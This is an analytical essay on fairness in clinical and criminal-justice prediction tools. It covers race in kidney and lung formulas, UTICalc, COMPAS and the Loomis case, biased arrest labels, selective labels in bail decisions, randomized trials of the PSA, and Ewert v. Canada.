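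Suppose, for example, that a hospital photographs most of group B with an old machine, which lowers the model's scores for sick patients in that group by 10 percentage points. The developer compensates by flagging members of B at a score of 40% instead of 50%, which makes the two groups' true positive rates equal. A second hospital buys the model but uses new machines for everyone. Its patients in group B don't have artificially low scores, so the lower threshold gives them more false alarms than group A.

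Models that encoded less information about race, sex and age often did better in new hospitals. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest considering this when choosing a model, rather than only looking for the smallest gap at the original hospital. This advice is useful for a developer who has no data from the hospitals that will buy the model, but it doesn't guarantee good results there, because differences in diseases, equipment and labelling habits may also affect groups unequally.

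Another approach is to fill gaps in the training data with artificial images. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on medical images and used them to create more examples of conditions and groups that were rare in the data. Adding these to the real images improved accuracy and reduced gaps between groups, including on data from other sources. The generator can learn from unlabelled images, which are much easier to collect than labelled ones. But it can't provide reliable information about patients who are entirely absent from the data, and if doctors have systematically missed a disease in one group, images generated from their labels may contain the same error.

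Larger models still have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined models that learn from X-rays paired with text instead of from a fixed list of diagnoses. Across five datasets from different parts of the world, these models underdiagnosed marginalised groups more than board-certified radiologists did, and black women were among the worst affected. The comparison with radiologists makes it harder to blame the whole gap on illness that is difficult for anyone to see.

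A hospital that wants to use such a model should therefore test it on its own patients first, with enough people from each group to detect a difference between groups. It should also use another method, such as a CT scan, to check the diagnoses of a random sample of patients, including some whose X-rays looked normal.

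## Should a model be told a person's race or sex?

*From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) reports that medical bodies have removed race from at least eight clinical formulas since 2020. The results so far don't support a general rule. Removing race has helped some black patients get treatment earlier, but it has also made some estimates less accurate. Much depends on whether developers can measure what race was standing in for. The same question arises about sex in the courts, where leaving it out can harm women.

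### What happens when the variable is left out

Leaving race out doesn't stop a model from inferring it from other features, and it doesn't correct a bad label. Leaving out a variable can also create a new error. Suppose that men make up 80% of defendants with two earlier convictions, and that 40% of these men and 20% of the women reoffend. A model that uses only the number of convictions will give everyone in this group a risk of 36% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20%). That is 4 percentage points too low for men and 16 too high for women. The smaller group gets the larger error because the average lies closer to the larger group's rate. Extra features will help only if they explain why the groups differ or reveal a defendant's sex, and in the second case the model is using sex indirectly.

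Behmard, Koshechkin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression*, report that their neural network, which predicted without using race which patients' kidney disease would get worse, underestimated black patients' risk by 3.8 percentage points on average. They then trained separate networks for black and white patients, and report a positive predictive value of about 64% in both groups. But the counts in their abstract give 58% for black patients and 67% for white patients, so the study is weak evidence for separate models.

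### The case against using race

Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, argue that race is a poor stand-in for biology. Genetic differences within a racial group may be greater than those between groups, so knowing a patient's race tells a doctor little about that patient's biology. Average differences between groups may come from diet, poverty or poor access to care. A formula that includes race treats these differences as fixed traits of black patients, and doctors then act on them.

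A clear example is a calculator for women who have had a caesarean and are considering a vaginal birth. The old version counted being black or Hispanic as a risk factor, and women in those groups had half the odds of getting a recommendation for vaginal birth. Researchers later found that higher rates of chronic high blood pressure explained the difference in risk, and in 2021 the developers replaced race with a history of high blood pressure. The calculator no longer lowers a black woman's score for high blood pressure she doesn't have, and it gives a more accurate score to a white woman who has the condition.

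This outcome was unusually good because the developers found the cause and doctors already recorded it. If the developers had only deleted race, the calculator would have overestimated some women's chances and underestimated others', as in the example of the two convictions. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues recommend a "race-aware" approach, which uses data on race to find and reduce inequality without treating race as biology.

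### Kidney function

Doctors use the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, to judge how well the kidneys filter blood. The usual formula starts from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. An eGFR that stays below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease, and US patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20.

At the same measured kidney function, black participants in the studies behind the formula had more creatinine on average than others. The 2009 version therefore multiplied the estimate for black patients by 1.159. If a doctor or clerk had recorded a patient as black, an eGFR that would otherwise have been 18 became about 21, which was too high for her to start accumulating waiting time for a transplant. In 2021 a task force of US kidney specialists recommended a new formula, refitted without race.

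The new race-free formula changed the disease stage of more than 5 million US adults, according to *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*. The share of black adults with an eGFR below 60 rose from 7.1% to 9.9%, while the share of other adults fell from 7.5% to 5.9%. These estimates also depend considerably on which race-free formula is used. *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* found that one developed in Europe gives higher shares, 11.3% for black adults and 9.0% for white adults.

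Compared with direct measurements, the 2021 formula tends to overestimate kidney function slightly in people who are not black and to underestimate it in black people, according to the review *CYSTATIN C*. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* bases its case for the old formula on these errors. Under the 2009 formula, an eGFR of 75 corresponded to nearly the same measured function in black and other patients, but under the 2021 formula it does not. This is a failure of calibration within groups, and a doctor could reasonably object to it. Underestimating function also has disadvantages for black patients, because doctors reduce the dose of some drugs, or withhold them, when kidney function seems low.

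A better measurement could make this choice unnecessary. Cystatin C is a protein that, like creatinine, builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, but its relation to kidney function varies less with race. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, an English study published in January 2026, found that two race-free formulas based on creatinine alone were less accurate in black than in white participants, but found no evidence of such a difference for formulas that included cystatin C. It also found that removing the race factor from the older formulas did not significantly reduce their accuracy for black participants, so the American multiplier may not suit black people in England.

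The clearest benefit of the reform has been in transplants. From 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to restore the waiting time that black candidates had lost under the old formula. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) describes a study of 181,314 candidates by Khazanchi and colleagues. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of black candidates and no significant change for other candidates.

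Other candidates may still have lost something, because donated kidneys are scarce and moving one person up the list moves others down. Black candidates made up 31% of the total, so if the number of transplants had stayed the same, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for them would have meant a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for the rest. A loss that small might be hard to detect. It would also fall on people who had unknowingly benefited from other patients' delays.

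Many black patients got no waiting time back. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* identified 274 eligible patients at one transplant centre, of whom 109 received a correction. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, and the rest had already received a transplant, left the list or died. Patients who had rarely seen a doctor before their kidneys failed would have been least able to prove how long they had been ill. Nationally, 32% of black candidates' listings received a correction in the policy's first year, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado.

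The repair also depended on knowing patients' race, because hospitals had to identify black candidates to recalculate their waiting times. Khazanchi's team needed the same information to measure the effect. The team warned that recent efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity in the US kidney registry could undo decades of progress in monitoring inequality, Lapid reported for Reuters in March 2026. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* quotes Khazanchi as saying that black patients still don't get transplants equitably.

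A score that rates the quality of donated kidneys also used to count the donor's race, and rated kidneys from black donors as worse. In 2024 the transplant network removed race and hepatitis C status from the score. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* compares the periods before and after the change. The share of black donors' kidneys that surgeons used rose from 66.9% to 71.5%, while the share for other donors rose from 70.1% to 72.1%. The share of black donors' kidneys in the worst category fell from 36% to 20%. Because the use of other donors' kidneys also rose, the new score probably doesn't explain the whole increase in the use of black donors' kidneys.

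Hospitals still differ in how far they have adopted the new eGFR formula (McGovern, *From Equation to Equity*, 2026). KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race.

### Lung function

Lung tests measure how much air a person can blow out. Doctors compare the result with the amount predicted for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. The older equations also used race, and predicted less for black people. Suppose a black man blows out 3 litres. If the equation predicts 3.5 litres, he is at 86% of normal, but if it predicts 4 litres, he is at 75% and may count as ill. The GLI Global equations, published in 2022, use the same standard for all races.

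Researchers can check a kidney function formula against a direct measurement, but Vyas and Levy point out that lung function has no such gold standard. Researchers therefore can't look up whether healthy black people have smaller lungs for their height or whether the "healthy" people in the original studies already had damage from polluted air and poor housing. If they did have such damage, the old equations treated the effects of injustice as normal.

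The two sets of equations predict symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well, but they classify different people as ill. Across the United States, the change would raise findings of one broad type of impairment by 141% among black people and lower them by 69% among white people. It would add about $1.1 billion a year to black veterans' disability payments and cut white veterans' payments by about $0.5 billion. A diagnosis can also make someone ineligible for certain jobs. Among people exposed to dust or fumes at work, about 754,000 more black adults would fail the lung standard for firefighters, and 1.27 million white adults would newly pass it. These projections assume everyone takes the test, and most of the people counted under the firefighter standard aren't applying for that job.

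Surgeons may also be less willing to remove a black patient's lung tumour if the new equations make his lungs look weaker. This could deny him a cure or spare him an operation that his lungs would not have tolerated.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs adopted the new kidney formula quickly but paused its switch to GLI Global, citing the concerns about disability payments and surgery. In a survey that Vyas and Levy discuss, about half of 66 lung clinicians said their laboratories had switched. Only 29% of those invited replied, and most respondents worked at academic centres, so the national share may well be lower.

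The best evidence that the new equations classify people correctly comes from following patients over time. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, a 2025 study led by Vyas, black patients whom the new equations reclassified from normal to abnormal later followed the same course as black patients classified as abnormal by both equations. White patients reclassified from abnormal to normal followed the same course as white patients classified as normal by both. This is a good test because later changes in the lungs don't depend on which equation a doctor used. But the patients came from a single centre, and Vyas and Levy belong to a group that works for equity in lung testing.

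### UTICalc and the children who changed category

UTICalc estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children aged 2 to 23 months. About 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have such an infection. Children this young can't give a urine sample on request, so doctors collect it with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The tool recommends a catheter if the risk is 2% or more. It then factors in the urine results and recommends antibiotics at 5%.

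The 2018 version gave black children a lower risk. The 2022 version dropped race and added two other features: whether the child had had such an infection before and how long the fever had lasted. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared the two versions on children whose urine cultures showed who was infected:

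| | 2018 version, with race | 2022 version, without race |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rate between black and other children | 44 points | 14 points |
| Share of children for whom it recommended a catheter | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| Average expected utility | 0.9504 | 0.9499 |
| Gap in expected utility | 0.0151 | 0.0068 |

The improvement in equal opportunity was large and statistically significant, but the researchers can't credit all of it to removing race, because the two new features were added at the same time. An earlier analysis found that removing race alone narrowed the gap in true positive rates but had a negligible effect on how many infections doctors would diagnose.

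Among 112 black children, the recommendation changed to a catheter for 27 and away from one for 7. Among 180 other children, it changed to a catheter for 8 and away from one for 35. The new version therefore recommended about as many catheters as before, but more for black children and fewer for the others.

Expected utility measures how good patients' outcomes should be on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate it, the researchers drew a tree of every possible course of events, such as "no catheter, infection missed", then gave each outcome a value and multiplied it by its probability. Average expected utility barely changed, and neither that change nor the change in the gap between groups was statistically significant. By the paper's formula, the small gap favoured black children in both versions. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a model's predictions can become fairer without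 making patients' outcomes fairer.

That conclusion depends on valuing outcomes by the size of the bill. They assumed $900 for a simple emergency visit, $1,300 for a visit with a catheter, $23.67 for the catheter and about $4 for antibiotics. A child with a missed infection comes back for another $900 visit and gets antibiotics. Antibiotics fail in 10% of infections, which also means a second visit. These values leave out pain, days of fever and possible kidney damage, which are the main reasons to look for an infection.

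The researchers then turned these bills into utilities by squaring each bill's distance from $1,117.50. They chose this figure so that using a catheter and not using one would come out equal in the tree at a risk of 2%, as they do in the real tool. A healthy child sent home for $900 and a healthy child who has an unnecessary catheter for $1,324 are almost equally far from $1,117.50, so the two outcomes have almost the same utility.

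The scale also makes large changes in the average almost impossible. A missed infection scores about 0.64 and a treated one about 0.9. If 7% of children are infected and a better model finds an extra tenth of the infections, the average rises by less than 0.002, though the improvement would matter to the parents of those extra children.

The analysis also has statistical problems. It takes an untested child's chance of infection from the model under study, so if the 2018 version underestimated black children's risk, the calculation would also undercount the infections that version missed. Recalibrating both versions left the average almost unchanged, which is somewhat reassuring. The change in the gap between groups is harder to interpret. The paper reports a change about three times its standard deviation, which would normally count as significant, but gives a p-value of 0.44.

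Still, switching a decision near a threshold should usually have a modest effect. If 2% is the right threshold, using a catheter and waiting are equally good at exactly 2% risk, so a child whose estimated risk moves from 1.9% to 2.1% gains little from the new decision. Changing the inputs matters most for people whose estimated risk was far from the truth.

### Sex and the sentencing of Eric Loomis

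Men reoffend more often than women on average. If this also holds for men and women with the same record, a score that ignores sex will overstate women's risk. COMPAS appears to have done this in Broward County. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk there reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Women were also 19.4% more likely than men to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for criminal history, age, race and later arrests. A judge who reads "high risk" the same way for everyone will therefore be too harsh on women. These figures count arrests, so they could also reflect police leniency towards women.

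Telling the model a defendant's sex would correct this, but it would raise some men's scores because they are men. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge had sentenced after seeing his COMPAS scores, argued that this use of sex violated his right to due process. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided his case in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

The court unanimously ruled against Loomis. He and the state's lawyers agreed that men reoffend more often on average, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), and the court reasoned that considering sex therefore makes the score more accurate. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). But the court required any report containing COMPAS scores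 to include warnings for judges, for example that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates members of minorities as higher risk, and that nobody had yet tested it in Wisconsin.

The decision is narrow because Loomis did not argue that using sex denied him the equal protection of the laws, the usual constitutional basis for challenging sex discrimination. That argument would have had a better chance. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had shown that police arrested about 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drunk driving. The Court thought this too weak a reason for treating all young men differently. A score that combines sex with many other facts is less crude than Oklahoma's law, so it is hard to predict how the Court would rule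 on one.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a rule that doesn't mention the trait but harms one group more, without a good enough reason. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a high school diploma for jobs that people without one could do well. The requirement excluded far more black than white applicants, and the Supreme Court ruled it illegal whether or not the employer meant to discriminate.

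Using race in a model risks disparate treatment, but leaving it out can still produce a disparate impact. Courts judge government use of race under strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and no more use of race than that purpose requires. They are less strict about sex, which helps explain why developers of court tools are more willing to use sex than race. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court sided with a black prisoner on death row whose own lawyer had called an expert who linked being black to future violence. Courts would probably reject a risk score that made the same link, even if it made the score more accurate.

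The rules on disparate treatment also make it risky to set separate thresholds by race, even to correct a bias. If a hospital offers extra care to black patients at a score of 40 and to white patients at 50, a white patient with a score of 45 can say that she would have been offered the care if she were black. Most hospitals receive federal money, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids recipients to discriminate by race. In 1991, Congress banned different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests.

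Correcting for race can be illegal even when the intention is good. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because few black candidates had done well enough. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court decided that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who would have been promoted, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been illegal. The Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions makes such corrections even riskier.

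Courts have left some room for remedies that address specific, proven discrimination. The kidney policy plausibly qualifies because it restores waiting time that black patients lost because of one identifiable formula. A hospital that had only found unequal true positive rates would have a weaker case. It would face less legal risk if it used race to test the model and then fixed the label or the inputs for everyone, so that no patient's treatment depended on race.

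Disparate-impact law would push hospitals and courts to look for these problems, but its reach is limited. The Constitution does not forbid a government rule merely because it affects races unequally. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court rejected statistics on race and the death penalty as proof of discrimination in a particular case. Title VI regulations have gone further, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private people cannot sue under them over disparate impact, which leaves enforcement to federal agencies.

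At the end of 2026, the federal government opposes such enforcement. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows, and directed agencies to give these cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provisions of its own Title VI regulations, which had covered the police forces and courts it funds. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers over disparate impact. States can also set their own rules. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge a charge, conviction or sentence with the kind of statistics that failed in *McCleskey*.

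## Can a court's risk tool be fair if it learns from arrests?

US courts and parole boards use risk tools at three stages. Before trial, tools such as the PSA estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime if released. At sentencing, tools such as COMPAS estimate whether a convicted person will reoffend, and a tool Virginia introduced in 2003 identifies low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Parole boards use similar tools to estimate what prisoners will do after release. Most of these tools add up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, identifies only one tool in use that relies on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

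These tools learn from arrests, convictions and missed hearings. They can't learn from crime itself, because nobody has a complete record of it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Utah trial of the PSA in which "new criminal activity" meant an arrest or citation for an offence that can lead to jail. A crime produces this label only if the police learn of it and find the person who did it. In 2019, police heard about only two in five violent victimisations, according to survey estimates cited in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021).

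Tests of the tools usually have the same limitation. In one review of pretrial tools, a random defendant with the recorded outcome scored higher than a random defendant without it between 64% and 73% of the time; guessing would give 50%. These percentages assume that the records are correct. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) warns that such tests can approve an algorithm that predicts its proxy well but its target badly.

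### Which crimes lead to arrest

Arrests are a poor proxy for drug crime and, judging by surveys, exaggerate black Americans' share of it. One reason is that police are concentrated in certain areas. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites a study of Seattle, where this concentration led to higher arrest rates for black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did the same.

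Researchers therefore often test risk tools against arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. Fogliato and colleagues checked whether these arrests are a better proxy, using police records from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. They looked at incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as black or white, and calculated how often the police made an arrest:

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, black offenders |
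|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Arrests reflect offending most accurately for murder, since most murders lead to an arrest and the arrest rates for black and white offenders are fairly close. The rates for rape are also close, but about three quarters of reported rapes lead to no arrest, so a tool would underestimate the danger from sex offenders of both races. For robbery and assault, police arrested white offenders at a much higher rate. A tool that learns from those arrests would tend to understate black offenders' risk relative to white offenders', which is the opposite of the error in drug arrests.

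Much of the racial gap in assault arrest rates comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were black. In Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each city, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But in the two cities combined, the arrest rate was 15 percentage points higher for white offenders, because black offenders were more likely to be in Memphis, where police made arrests less often.

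Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations for low arrest rates in places with many black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against black people, who are the victims in most assaults by black offenders. Or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. If the first explanation is right, police neglect wrongs black victims and also lowers the risk scores that a tool gives black defendants.

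These figures can't provide a simple correction for race. After the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the size, and sometimes the direction, of the link between the offender's race and arrest depended on which incidents they included. The records also omit unreported crimes, count wrongful arrests as correct, and list most Hispanic people as white.

A missed hearing is a better label than an arrest in one respect, because a court can record it regardless of where the police patrol. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that use such outcomes. But a defendant may miss a hearing because they missed a bus, and missed hearings can be hard to predict. In Pennington County, South Dakota, the PSA's score for new arrests had fair validity and its score for missed hearings had poor validity, according to *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025).

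### How more data can make predictions worse

Developers often give a model every feature they have, on the theory that training will ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this can backfire when the label is biased. Let Y be the target, L the proxy label, Z the feature in question and X the other features. Their rule is to drop Z if

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(L, Z | X) have opposite signs.

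Each covariance describes whether the outcome tends to rise or fall with Z among people with the same X. If the covariances have opposite signs, a model that predicts L from X alone has a mean squared error for Y no higher than that of a model that also uses Z. The rule assumes that the larger model's predictions change linearly with Z.

Their main example is the neighbourhood where a defendant lives. Suppose that half of all offences lead to an arrest in a heavily policed area and a quarter do in a lightly policed one. Two people each had 2 arrests last year, so the first probably committed about 4 offences and the second about 8. The average in both areas is 4, and people with unusual records tend to become more typical, so suppose that the second person moves halfway back to the average next year:

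| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 4 | 6 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2 | 1.5 |

Among people with the same number of past arrests, those in the heavily policed area will later be arrested more often but commit fewer offences than those in the less policed area. A model that uses neighbourhood will predict arrests better, but it will give the higher score to the person less likely to offend. A model that uses only the number of past arrests will give both people the same score. This is a smaller error, though it still misses the greater risk of the person in the less policed area.

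Adding a person's neighbourhood to the model helps it predict arrests by showing where police make them, but training can't distinguish this from information about crime. If arrests differed from crime only by random noise unrelated to the features, adding features would generally help the model predict crime.

Opposite signs are a sufficient reason to drop a feature, but not a necessary one. The algebra behind the rule implies that dropping Z also reduces the error when its covariance with the label is positive and its covariance with the target is less than half as large. For example, suppose that a man in Memphis and a man in Nashville each have a 40% chance of committing one assault that the police hear about. At the arrest rates above, their chances of arrest are about 10% and 22%, so a tool that knew the city would give the man in Nashville about twice the score for the same risk.

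Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They had real data on new arrests but not on new crimes, which they had to simulate. Adding the level of policing to age and past arrests made predictions of crime worse in simulations where people from heavily policed areas offended less than otherwise similar people elsewhere, and better where they offended sufficiently more. The test therefore doesn't establish whether this county should leave out the neighbourhood, because arrest records alone can't show how a feature relates to crime.

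Medical data allow a more direct test because they can include the target itself. The researchers used a synthetic copy of the patient data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study of cost-based risk scores. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 features and another to predict it from 128, which excluded past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the 128-feature model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more black patients.

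### Learning only from released defendants

Bail tools have a second problem, called selective labels, because the records contain outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. If judges jailed the most worrying people because of something they noticed that the file omits, a model trained on the rest will underestimate the risk of releasing everyone. Depending on how judges chose whom to release, the model can reverse their bias, as Rambachan and Roth showed for police searches.

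Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known attempt to solve this problem in a 2018 study that compared an algorithm with New York judges. The study relied on the court assigning cases at random to judges who differed in leniency. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss the study at length.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss a hearing. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss a hearing. From the lenient judge's 90, the researchers have the algorithm pick the 10 it would jail, those with the highest predicted risk. If 6 of those 10 missed a hearing, only 12 of the remaining 80 did, so the algorithm has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The researchers can make this comparison because the lenient judge released all 90, so they know which of them missed a hearing.

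In these projections, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly means missed hearings, so these figures avoid much of the bias in arrest records, but they also measure public safety less directly than the word suggests.

The comparison also showed that the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as defendants with a 48% risk. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk people who faced a minor charge and too harsh with low-risk people who faced a serious one. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits more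 consistently, though such a model could also copy their prejudices consistently.

The method solves only part of the selective-labels problem. It works well for estimating what would happen if lenient judges became stricter, but it can't show what defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have done if released. For those people, the researchers had to try a range of assumptions about what judges had noticed. Rambachan later reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Using an algorithm's decisions where these judges made such mistakes improved results, but whether to replace all decisions depended on how much weight one gives each type of error. All of these gains require the court to follow the algorithm's recommendations.

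### What judges do with a score

Judges often ignore the tool's recommendation. Kentucky introduced a pretrial tool to reform bail, but it widened the racial gap in releases without increasing releases overall. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges more often ignored advice to be lenient when the defendant was black than when a similar defendant was white. In Virginia, black defendants tended to get longer sentences when judges departed from the sentencing tool's advice. The tool's influence also faded over time.

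Other results are more encouraging but less reliable. A 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies found that courts with risk tools incarcerated somewhat fewer people and saw slightly less reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Places that adopt a tool often make other changes at the same time. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) reports that New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, reduced their use of jail through wide-ranging reforms that included a risk tool, so the tool's effect can't be separated from that of the other reforms in these results.

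Randomized trials can separate the two. In Dane County, Wisconsin, and later in four Utah counties, researchers randomly decided whether the judge would receive the PSA and its recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County. The Utah data cover 9,855 cases. These percentages follow from the counts in the two papers:

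| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge chose release without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The tool recommended release about equally often in both places, but it was harsher than the judge in Dane County and much more lenient than the judges in Utah. Whether a tool would reduce detention depends heavily on the judges it advises. In both trials, decisions matched the recommendations about 6 percentage points more often when judges had the score. Even with the score, Utah's judges departed from the recommendation in just over half of cases, nearly always to require bail where the tool had recommended release.

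Random assignment also avoids part of the selective-labels problem. Suppose that in each half of the trial, 100 people would commit a new crime if released without bail. The judge releases 60 of them without bail when not shown the score, and 50 when shown it. The researchers don't know the total of 100, but they observe 60 crimes in one half and 50 in the other. Because the halves are alike, the judge must have required bail from 10 more of these people when shown the score.

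Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning and found no significant change in the Dane County judge's error rates, either overall or among white or non-white arrestees. They also estimated that the tool alone would have required bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble, and that this pattern was particularly strong for non-white arrestees. That seems to conflict with the New York result, but the New York researchers built a more complex algorithm, compared it with different judges, and chose its threshold to match the judges' release rate.

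Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. The Utah results, published a few months later, suggest that a modest effect can still matter. The share of arrestees released without cash bail rose from 18.3% to 23.6%, a difference far too large to be due to chance in a trial of this size. By the paper's counts, about 16% of people had a new arrest within two years when the judge did not see the score, and 17% when the judge did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone granted release without bail can still be kept in jail by another case or an immigration hold.

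In a 2025 study of 62 judges, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. Judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses did little to predict misconduct. A court could benefit from finding out which judges override well, and why.

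A judge couldn't tell from even a perfect risk score whether bail would prevent a crime, because the score estimates only what a defendant will do if released without bail. Imai and colleagues distinguish defendants who would not offend with or without bail, those who would offend only without it, those who would offend either way, and those who would offend only if bail were set, perhaps because they lost a job in jail. A perfect score would be equally high for defendants who would offend only without bail and those who would offend either way, even though bail would prevent crime only in the first group.

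### *Ewert v. Canada*

A tool may also work less well for a group that researchers largely left out when they developed it. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in a Canadian federal prison, objected to five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual offending. Researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and nobody had shown that they worked equally well for Indigenous prisoners. The results could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole.

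In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in Ewert's favour on a narrow point. A statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The majority held that this duty covers test results, and that the service had broken it by using the tools for years without investigating a concern it knew about. The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. It left open whether the service would have to stop using them, since that would depend on what the research found.

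This is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, because a prisoner cannot test a tool on thousands of other prisoners. A similar concern arises in the United States, where the PSA predicted both missed hearings and new arrests in Pennington County better for white people than for Native Americans. A court would also need to check whether the tool overestimates Native Americans' risk, because less accurate scores are not necessarily harsher.

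### Should courts stop using risk scores?

Many campaigners want courts to abandon risk tools. In 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community organisations signed a statement opposing the use of these tools before trial. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had promoted them, withdrew its support.

Abolitionists argue that a risk tool turns records of biased policing into a number that looks neutral, which makes it easier for a judge to defend jailing someone. They also object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, especially when most of the predictions are wrong. In the Dane County trial, only 5% of arrestees had a new violent offence on record. A flag that picked out people at three times the average risk would still be wrong about 85% of them. Finally, a court can prevent some missed hearings by offering everyone text messages or bus tickets, without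 predicting who would otherwise miss court.

The usual reply is that judges would still make predictions without the tools. They too rely on criminal records, and their reasoning is harder to inspect. In one British experiment on bail decisions, a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of about three quarters of the participants, although judges say they weigh many factors. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites this research as evidence that judges decide by simple rules of thumb. Anyone with the PSA's formula can work out how it would score a thousand imaginary defendants, which is not possible with a judge, though researchers can compare judges who get similar cases.

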